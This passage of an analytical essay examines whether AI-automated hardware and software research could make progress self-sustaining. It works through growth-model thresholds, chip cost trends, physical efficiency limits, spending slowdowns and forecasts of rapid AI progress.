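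Jalapeño fits the first description, because engineers led the project and used AI to work faster. Redwood is closer to the second. Writing and checking a circuit description for an AI accelerator would normally take a team, but for Redwood two people supplied only the specification. However, it is much simpler than a leading data-centre chip and has not yet had to work in silicon.

People also still choose the goals and decide when a design is good enough. In *Architecture 2.0*, the computer scientist Reddi expects AI to move architects' work "upward", towards setting aims, judging evidence and taking responsibility for the final decision. If people keep doing these tasks, they could become the slowest part of the process. But if the tasks require few people, a small number of architects could direct far more research than today.

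Partial automation of research could be enough to matter. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research needs only 5% automation elsewhere to produce runaway growth. AI probably already does more than 5% of the work on some chip designs. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for process, materials and equipment research.

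## Would chip research done by AI sustain itself?

AI would have to do only a fifth of hardware research for progress in chips to sustain itself, based on the usual estimate of diminishing returns. But that estimate comes from decades when denser chips were also much cheaper. More recent data suggest a third to a half, and the share would rise further as chips approached physical limits. Even if AI did more than the required share, factory delays and tasks that AI cannot do could keep any acceleration slow.

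### How fields of research speed each other up

Davidson and colleagues model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better AI software helps chip researchers.

Take hardware (H) and software (S), which grow at rates g_H and g_S. Each has its own diminishing returns, β_H and β_S. Let σ_H be the percentage by which hardware research speeds up when software gets 1% better, and σ_S the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware gets 1% better. Growth in each field stays constant if help from the other field exactly offsets the rising difficulty:

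σ_H · g_S = β_H · g_H

σ_S · g_H = β_S · g_S

Multiplying these equations together cancels the growth rates and leaves σ_H · σ_S = β_H · β_S. Growth in both fields therefore accelerates if

σ_H · σ_S > β_H · β_S

Suppose β is 0.2 for hardware and 1 for software, so the right-hand side is 0.2. If both spillovers are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and growth accelerates. If both are 0.4, the product is 0.16 and growth slows.

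### The 20%, 17% and 13% thresholds

Automation strengthens these spillovers, because AI researchers get more done when either chips or software improve. Davidson and colleagues calculate how much automation would make growth explosive. The threshold is 20% if AI automates only hardware research, 17% if it automates software and hardware research equally, and 13% if it automates every sector equally.

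A simplified version of the model reproduces these numbers. Let AI do a share f of the research tasks in a field, while a fixed number of people do the rest:

R = C^f · L^(1−f)

R is research effort, L is human work and C is AI work. C is the product of the AI work that software gets from each unit of computation, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, and the money invested in computers. If any of these three rises by 1%, C also rises by 1% and research effort rises by f%. In this model, f therefore equals φ, the strength of the link from better technology to more research.

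Growth accelerates if

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_Y + f_G · r_G / (1 − α) > 1

Each term is one feedback loop, and gives the percentage by which AI work grows when there is already 1% more of it.

- f_S · r_S is the software loop. f_S is the share of software research that AI does, and r_S is the return to software research.
- f_H · r_H is the same loop for hardware.
- f_Y is the share of ordinary production that AI does. More AI work means more output, which pays for more computers.
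- f_G · r_G / (1 − α) is the loop through research in the rest of the economy, which also raises output. α is capital's share of income, about one third. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra machines and buildings that higher output pays for.

Take r as 5 for hardware and 1 for software. For the rest of the economy, the β of 3.4 measured by Bloom and colleagues gives an r of about 0.29. If AI does the same share f everywhere it is used, the condition becomes:

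| What AI automates | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | (1 + 5)f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and production | (1 + 5 + 1 + 0.44)f > 1 | 13% |

Hardware contributes 5 of the 7.44 in the last row, so even the economy-wide threshold depends mostly on how easy chips are to improve.

Passing the threshold by a small margin changes little for decades. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years today and AI does 25% of hardware research. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by only 3.5%, and the equation takes 72 years to reach infinity. That time falls to 12 years if AI does half the research and to 4.5 years if it does all of it.

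The share f must be measured against all research inputs, including physical ones. If thinking makes up 60% of inputs and AI cannot replace the other 40%, AI has to do a third of the thinking for f to reach 20%.

### Forethought's 65%

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar view a year earlier. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for building AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and make more chips.

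*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate by itself after full automation. The estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They rise to 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three.

Their estimate for chip technology starts from an r of about 5 and adjusts it four times:

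1. Thinking makes up an assumed 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to 3.
2. Better chips allow companies to train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. This roughly doubles r to 6.
3. Researchers have already made the easiest improvements, so r is probably nearer 4 by now.
4. Some experts think that current chip technology is close to its limits, which lowers r by an unstated amount, though it probably stays "comfortably above 1".

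The first step is the same as setting f_H to 0.6 in the condition above, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. The second is the most questionable, because it counts a gain that appears only after a company trains a new, larger model. Without it, the third step would leave r at about 2, which is still enough. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust to these adjustments, but much less robust to the starting value. If r started at 2, multiplying by 0.6 would leave 1.2, and any further reduction could bring it below 1.

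The 65% figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and comes from a self-described rough note. It excludes human obstacles such as regulation.

Their higher figure for chip production rests on a simpler argument. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output at least doubles when inputs double, unless raw materials become scarce. But this loop produces more chips rather than better ones. It would help hardware research by increasing the number of AI researchers, and it needs robots that can run an entire supply chain.

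### Why GATE's return looks lower

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, contains a similar equation for hardware. In the notation used here, it is

(dH/dt)/H = θ · I^λ / H^β

H is the computation per year that a dollar of hardware buys, I is annual spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation matches recent growth of 27.5% a year. The default values are λ = 0.14 and β = 0.077, which make r about 1.8.

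Epoch AI starts from nearly the same evidence that gives an r of 5, even though its result looks far more pessimistic. It uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), which is based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. That estimate is the return to research *effort*, whereas GATE's 1.8 is the return to research *spending*. Epoch AI assumes that a 1% increase in spending raises effort by only about 0.35%, presumably because part of the money goes to higher salaries. Doubling the budget then adds just 27% to effort.

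With an r of 5, research effort must grow by 15% per doubling of hardware to keep progress steady. In GATE, spending must grow by 46% per doubling. If companies could buy AI researchers as easily as they buy computers, spending and effort would rise together, and GATE's r would return to 5.2.

GATE also assumes that extra research speeds up progress much less in the short run. Before the adjustment for spending, its λ is 0.4, so ten times the research effort gives only 2.5 times the pace. The lower λ does not affect the automation threshold, which depends only on r. But with AI doing all hardware research, the equation would reach infinity in 11 years instead of 4.5. The evidence for this λ is thin. Epoch AI took it from research on Stockfish, a chess program, because it had the best data available. Unlike chip researchers, chess programmers don't have to wait for wafers to be made.

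### If chips are harder to improve

All these estimates rely on an r of about 5 for hardware. The best-documented estimate of that number, equivalent to a β of 0.2, comes from the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014. For most of that time, doubling the number of transistors on a chip also made computing much cheaper. The loop depends on that fall in price, because a fixed budget can run more AI researchers only if computation gets cheaper.

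If β is 1 instead, r is also 1, and the condition for hardware alone becomes f > 1. The threshold rises from 20% to 100%, so hardware research could not sustain itself until AI did all of it, including the physical experiments. The table gives the thresholds for several values, with everything else unchanged.

| Hardware β | Hardware r | Hardware research only | Software and hardware research | All research and production |
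|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | impossible | 59% | 32% |

The last row corresponds to the recent record of cost per transistor, which gives an r of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. If cheaper transistors were the only way to make computing cheaper, hardware progress could not sustain itself, however much of the research AI did.

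But better chip designs have continued to make computing cheaper. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm improves performance on transformers, the main type of AI model, by at most 2.9 times, compared with the factor of eight that three full generations of Moore's law would have given. Specialised designs made at 12 nm can outperform general-purpose designs made at 7 nm by 2.5 times when running models and 2.2 times when training them. The paper concludes that research on chip design now yields more than research on manufacturing.

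The price-performance of AI chips, which includes these gains, suggests an r of about 3, so the best single guess for the hardware-only threshold is a third. If design and manufacturing research grew at the same rate, this r is the sum of about 2.3 from design and 0.7 from manufacturing, through cheaper transistors. If AI did no manufacturing research, it would then have to do about 43% of design research (1/2.3). That share is high but not implausible, since AI already does the most in design.

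But some of the largest design gains, such as switching to shorter numbers, can happen only once. If the return to design research fell to 1 as these gains ran out, total r would be 1.7 and the threshold for all hardware research would be 59%. AI-run design research might therefore accelerate for a few years and then slow down, unless it produced new gains of similar size.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the rising difficulty of improving chips hardly matters once AI does the research. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, is growing about tenfold a year, so companies could match the 18-fold rise in researchers behind Moore's law in little more than a year. But most of that growth comes from better software and from spending more on chips, as the paper partly acknowledges. If only price-performance improved, at 32% a year, an 18-fold rise would take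 about ten years. That is still much faster than chips got harder to improve between 1971 and 2014. The argument is therefore sound if AI can do *all* the research and β stays low, but we can infer little from it about a world in which AI does a third of the research.

### Waiting for factories

AI researchers benefit from a better chip design only after a factory has made the chips. Forethought estimates that training a new model, the main delay in the software loop, takes about three months. Bringing new technology into a chip factory and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, in which construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region.

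These delays do not change the automation thresholds, which depend on how strongly each step responds rather than how quickly. But the delays do prevent the sudden finish in Moravec's and Yudkowsky's equations, because research can use only chips that factories have already delivered. If a new design takes a year to reach delivery, research runs on year-old designs no matter how fast newer ones improve.

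New chips also replace old ones gradually. As GATE emphasises, better software can improve every computer at once, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, based on a supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average. If a company replaced 30% of its chips in a year with ones twice as powerful, its total computing power would rise by 30% rather than doubling. AI companies avoid much of this delay today by buying so many additional chips, which takes growing amounts of outside money.

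AI-run research would probably focus on improvements that can be made quickly. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* reports that a design cycle takes three to four months at 12 nm and six to nine months at 3 nm, so automated search could run about twice as many rounds on the older node in the same time. Designers can also improve a chip without changing the factory. These options would keep the loop fast for a while, but they improve chip designs without making transistors cheaper.

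### Work that cannot be split among more researchers

In the growth equations, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, disputes this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, each depending on the results of the last.

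Chip manufacturing has the same problem. A wafer takes months to process, so a team that needs results from complete wafers can do about three or four rounds of experiments a year. A million AI researchers could add more experiments to each round if the factory had room, but they would still have to wait for the wafers before starting the next round. Tests of a single manufacturing step are faster but reveal less about how the whole process will work.

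Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. This includes systems for coordinating AI agents and accurate simulators that let them test many ideas at once. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology under study, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise indefinitely. A high r measured from history cannot show which of these will happen, because past research teams never grew fast enough to reach the limit on parallelization.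 Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

AI teams may be easier to expand than human ones because copies of a model start with the same knowledge, don't need years of training and can share their results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies tend to think alike, which makes them more likely to duplicate each other's work, though future models could be more varied.

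Trammell's article is mainly about AI software, where experiments need only computers. The constraint is probably tighter in manufacturing research, which still depends on tests on wafers. Faster chips should make better simulators possible, which would help loosen this constraint too, but nobody has measured how quickly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping.

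### Tasks that AI cannot do

The simplified model also assumes that AI work can always make up for missing human work. If AI does 20% of the tasks, each doubling of its output raises research effort by 15%, even after AI has become a million times more productive. In practice, the gains shrink once most of a project's time is spent waiting for people.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Chip design probably does well on all three. Manufacturing research is likely to do worse, particularly on the last, because its wafer experiments are slow and essential.

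Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, because the part of the project that delays the rest keeps shrinking as AI takes over more tasks.

Suppose AI's part of a project already takes almost no time, so the pace depends on the tasks AI cannot do. Research effort then rises only as the time for those tasks falls. To sustain growth at a β of 0.2, that time must fall by 13% with each doubling of hardware (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87). The required cut is 21% at a β of 0.33 and 50% at a β of 1. At one doubling every 2.5 years, these are cuts of about 5%, 9% and 24% a year. If growth accelerated, the cuts would have to come faster too.

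A cut of 5–9% a year seems achievable in chip design, because AI agents have quickly progressed from writing fragments of a circuit to completing whole designs. Such a cut is much less certain for factory experiments. To reduce the time spent on them, AI would have to choose experiments well enough that engineers need fewer, or speed up the machines that process wafers.

The reply by Davidson and colleagues is therefore a condition rather than a forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly treats the reply as indirect evidence that automating both software and hardware research fast enough "could in principle" overcome the bottlenecks. It also cautions that the research on diminishing returns relies on limited data and simplified models.

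### How much room is left

Any acceleration must end when chips approach physical limits. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the energy efficiency of current chip technology, measured in arithmetic operations per joule, could improve about 100-fold. They estimate that chips could improve about a million-fold in total before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information.

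The larger figure is based on Landauer's limit, at which one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. The calculation uses 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go beyond this.

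The smaller figure comes from an Epoch AI study of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit used in nearly all processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, added up the energy that an operation uses in two places:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + energy to charge the wires

One estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency assumes that an operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each using 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and makes similar assumptions about the length, number and voltage of the wires. Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so there is room for a 200-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000. The range is wide because little is known about the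 smallest practical number of switches and wires.

According to the study, the two limits differ because even the most efficient switch in its range uses about ten times Landauer's minimum, each operation takes more switches than erasures, and moving data through wires takes extra energy. Getting much closer to Landauer's limit would require replacing the technology that the industry has refined for decades.

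If the central estimate of a 200-fold improvement is right, chips have about 7.6 doublings left. At the recent pace of Nvidia's chips, which improved roughly threefold in four years, that would take about 19 years. If AI accelerated progress, chips could reach the limit much sooner.

The approaching limit would also make acceleration harder to start. GATE multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance left, measured in orders of magnitude, so halfway to the limit growth is half what it would otherwise be. If hardware can improve 200-fold before reaching the limit, this lowers the growth rate by 0.19% (1/ln 200) over the first 1% of improvement. The hardware-only threshold therefore rises from 20% to 39% if β is 0.2, and from 33% to 52% if β is 0.33. If AI did all the research and β were 0.2, growth would still accelerate, but it would peak at about six times its initial rate after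 a 57-fold improvement and then decline. With 6.5 orders of magnitude to go and the same β, the threshold would be only 27% at first.

These calculations treat a limit on energy efficiency as a limit on price-performance, which may be too pessimistic. As Ho and colleagues note, energy is a small part of the cost of computation today, so computing could keep getting cheaper for other reasons, such as lower manufacturing costs. GATE sets a much higher ceiling on price-performance, 100,000 times today's level, assuming electricity at a tenth of its current price and chips that last ten years. It also compares the 4-bit limit with the H100's 16-bit performance. Using 16-bit numbers for both would lower the ceiling to about 10,000 times today's level.

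If hardware could improve by another four to six orders of magnitude, progress could accelerate for a long time, but CMOS can provide only the first two in energy efficiency. Further gains in energy efficiency would require new devices and materials, and research on those relies heavily on factory experiments.

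## What do these trends mean for forecasts of rapid AI progress?

Most AI forecasts for the next few years depend little on whether transistors get cheaper. Companies have increased the computing power used for their AI models mainly by spending more, and some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up through better software alone. Chip costs would matter much more if spending stopped growing before AI could do most research.

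### How much growth comes from better chips

Since 2020, the computation that goes into training leading language models has grown 5-fold a year, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. A dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much training each year (5/3.5). Because these factors multiply, logarithms show how much each contributed:

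more spending: ln 3.5 / ln 5 ≈ 78%

more computation per dollar: ln 1.43 / ln 5 ≈ 22%

Chip sales give a different split. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which accounts for 44% of that growth. If performance per dollar grew at its slower long-run rate of 32% a year, it would account for 30%.

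The computing power used for training has grown faster than the computing power of chips sold because companies run each training job for longer and give it a larger share of their chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, since a training run cannot use more chips than exist, and a run that lasted for years would be out of date before it finished. Growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed, from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

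How long a tenfold increase in training compute takes depends on what keeps growing:

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance, as since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Price-performance only, at the 2023–2025 rate | 49% | 5.8 years |
| Price-performance only, at the long-run rate | 32% | 8.3 years |
| The same, but with flat transistor costs | 20–25% | 10–13 years |
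| Cheaper transistors only | 5–10% | 24–45 years |

The 20–25% range leaves out the 5–9% a year by which transistors probably got cheaper between 28 nm and N3. The 49% rate needs little correction, because most of that gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use the same 5 nm node family as the H100. Flat transistor costs therefore slow the growth of price-performance but do not stop it. If designers also ran out of ways to get more from each transistor, training compute could grow only as fast as budgets.

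### When spending has to slow

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that spending on training systems cannot keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. A leading 2026 training system, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, has about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. It costs $22–28 billion, and the cost of such systems has been rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and a 2030 system $770 billion. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but thinks nobody will spend $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then.

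If budgets stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. In this forecast, training systems become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years. If transistor costs were flat, that second increase would take 27 to 31 years.

One reader replied that chip makers' profit margins would collapse once investment slowed. Nesov answered that these margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would cut less than three years from the 22. The same reader expected factories to keep making more chips. Nesov doubted this would help a company with a fixed budget, because wafers are getting more complicated to produce and so probably won't get cheaper. Another reader guessed that if computing growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress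 wouldn't become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of the chips they have.

So far the growth has continued. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than the roughly 1.1 million of Nesov's 2026 system. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which is slower than Nesov's trend, which leads to about 15 million during 2028. This gap is only weak evidence of an early slowdown, because companies can train one model across several data centres. Epoch AI thinks that current trends can continue through 2030. Besides money, local opposition can limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

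Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay particular AI abilities. They measured ability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

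In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. If training and experiments grow together, then

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of computing

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1% more training compute, and r is the return to software research. With their values of about 0.45 for k and 0.95 for r, the multiplier is about 0.9. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They tested k on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. The results fitted a straight line well on logarithmic axes, though they levelled off slightly for the largest models.

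OpenAI's projections, which the news site The Information reported in 2025, show computing growing at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, the delay even for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

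These dates come from extending a trend that ended in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The delays will be shorter if AI improves more before spending slows.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so flat transistor costs would lengthen the delays they project. In the extreme case where spending does not grow, the time horizon would double every 2.8 years if computation per dollar rose 32% a year, and every 3.5 to 4.3 years if transistor costs stayed flat.

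### What forecasting models assume about chips

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when somebody could afford it. Cotra extrapolated the falling price of computation and arrived at a median date of 2050. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later models kept this method but also included AI automating software and hardware research, which brings the date forward. Flat transistor costs would have delayed Cotra's date, because that forecast had no feedback loop to make up for slower progress in chips.

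Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the foundation Open Philanthropy splits progress into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars

If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the effective compute of the largest training runs grows 15-fold a year (3 from software × 1.43 from chip price-performance × 3.5 from spending). In logarithmic terms, spending accounts for 46% of that growth, software 41% and chips 13%. If AI immediately tripled the growth rate of price-performance, effective compute would grow only about a quarter faster.

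For the same reason, flat transistor costs slow progress only slightly while budgets are growing. Losing 5–9% a year for six years would put training compute two to four months behind its present path. If training grew only as fast as chip sales, it would fall four to seven months behind.

A delay of months is small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and relies on current trends in computing and automation. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. An early halt to spending growth could change this forecast, but flat transistor costs would barely affect it.

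The scenario *AI 2027*, in which companies automate coding in 2027, depends even less on chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses it as the example of a fast takeoff, in which better software produces an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months and chips become important only later. Over a single year, a few percentage points of price-performance make almost no difference. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later built a model with 33 parameters. In that model's fast timelines, superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031, mainly because AI automates coding and acquires superhuman judgement about research, so this forecast is also fairly insensitive to chip costs.

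80,000 Hours uses Epoch AI's GATE model as its example of a slow takeoff, in which AI, chips and robots gradually speed one another up over 5 to 20 years. Flat transistor costs matter more here because the losses accumulate. After 20 years, a dollar would buy about a seventh to a third of the computation it would otherwise have bought. The hardware loop would also be weaker.

Bloom and colleagues found that the number of transistors per chip doubled five times, a 32-fold increase, for each doubling of investment. 80,000 Hours cites this work in support of the hardware loop, but incorrectly summarises the result as a five-fold increase in computing power.

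### Could better software be enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could progress rapidly without better chips. Once AI can do all AI research, companies could use the chips they already own to run far more AI researchers than there are human ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that they could run the equivalent of millions of engineers, compared with probably fewer than 10,000 people working on leading AI systems today. The AI researchers would make software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them, or better ones.

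This loop accelerates if the return to software research is above 1. Forethought finds that this is probably the case, because software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing. It concludes that AI could improve dramatically within months. In March 2025, Davidson thought it most likely that three years of progress would happen in one year, and possible that ten years would. Flat transistor costs don't affect the argument, because it already assumes fixed hardware.

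Sceptics reply that researchers need computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips could give each of them only a thousandth as much computing. Forethought answers that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could get more done on the same chips.

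A software-only explosion, in which software improves rapidly without growing compute, could work only if small experiments show what will help large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic progress was 1.5-fold a year for small training runs but 2.5-fold for the largest. Some of what looks like better software may therefore depend on growing compute.

Davidson (2026) accepts this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but expects the effect to be small. An invented example shows how a company could measure it. Suppose it trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so software seems to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tries the new algorithms with only 10²⁵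 operations, the old ones can match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain with compute held at its 2025 level is only 2.5-fold.

In this example the return to research would be 24% lower than it first appeared (ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76). Davidson thinks the real correction is smaller, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and compute grows little in that time. But even a small correction could matter, because the returns used by Whitfill and colleagues (0.95) and Cunningham and colleagues (1) are already close to the threshold.

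Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic interpretation. Engineers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

Nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. One attempt to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and computing was inconclusive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, but the company evidently now thinks AI labour is worth some of its research computing.

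If a shortage of experiments does hold back research, chip costs matter again. Once budgets stop growing, a company can get more computing for experiments only as chips improve, and that computing would grow roughly a fifth to a third more slowly if transistor costs stayed flat.

### Is the software loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise in AI capabilities to make AI research about 15% more productive. Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

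return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, because the ECI rises by roughly 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume better software has the same effect as more compute. The gain per point must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

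The 9% comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4).

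The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) compares it with a survey that found about a twofold gain, and urges caution about both. A twofold gain would amount to only 4% per point. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the true gain at Anthropic is plausibly above twofold, because its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. But faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one estimate suggests, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

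There are also reasons to think the loop is closer to the threshold. The 9% is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If AI's contribution rose from twofold to fourfold over the last five points, the recent gain would be 15% per point. The threshold could also be lower. In one 2026 estimate from the paper's survey of the evidence, software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%. But inputs may have accelerated too, which would raise the threshold again.

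The loop is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, but how far it falls short is uncertain, and the gap may be shrinking. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert forecast a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Professional-level forecasters put it at 8%.

Flat transistor costs would not change this test, which holds compute fixed, but they would slightly slow the capability gains from growing compute. Using the same 6.5-point slope, growing budgets add about 8 ECI points a year and better price-performance adds about 2.3. Cheaper transistors account for at most 0.6 of those 2.3 points. The slope is only a rough guide, because adding another 7 points a year from software gives a total of about 17, more than the 14 a year that leading models have actually gained.

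### The jump in pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that could be a sign of faster software progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

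If AI's help with research caused the change, the software loop may be stronger than the calibration suggests. gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply delayed research and unused computing together. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

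The size of the jump is consistent with catching up. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, compared with about 0.07 over the previous three years. Averaged over the whole period, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, only about twice the old rate. But a lasting acceleration would look the same at first, and it will take more models to tell the two apart. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

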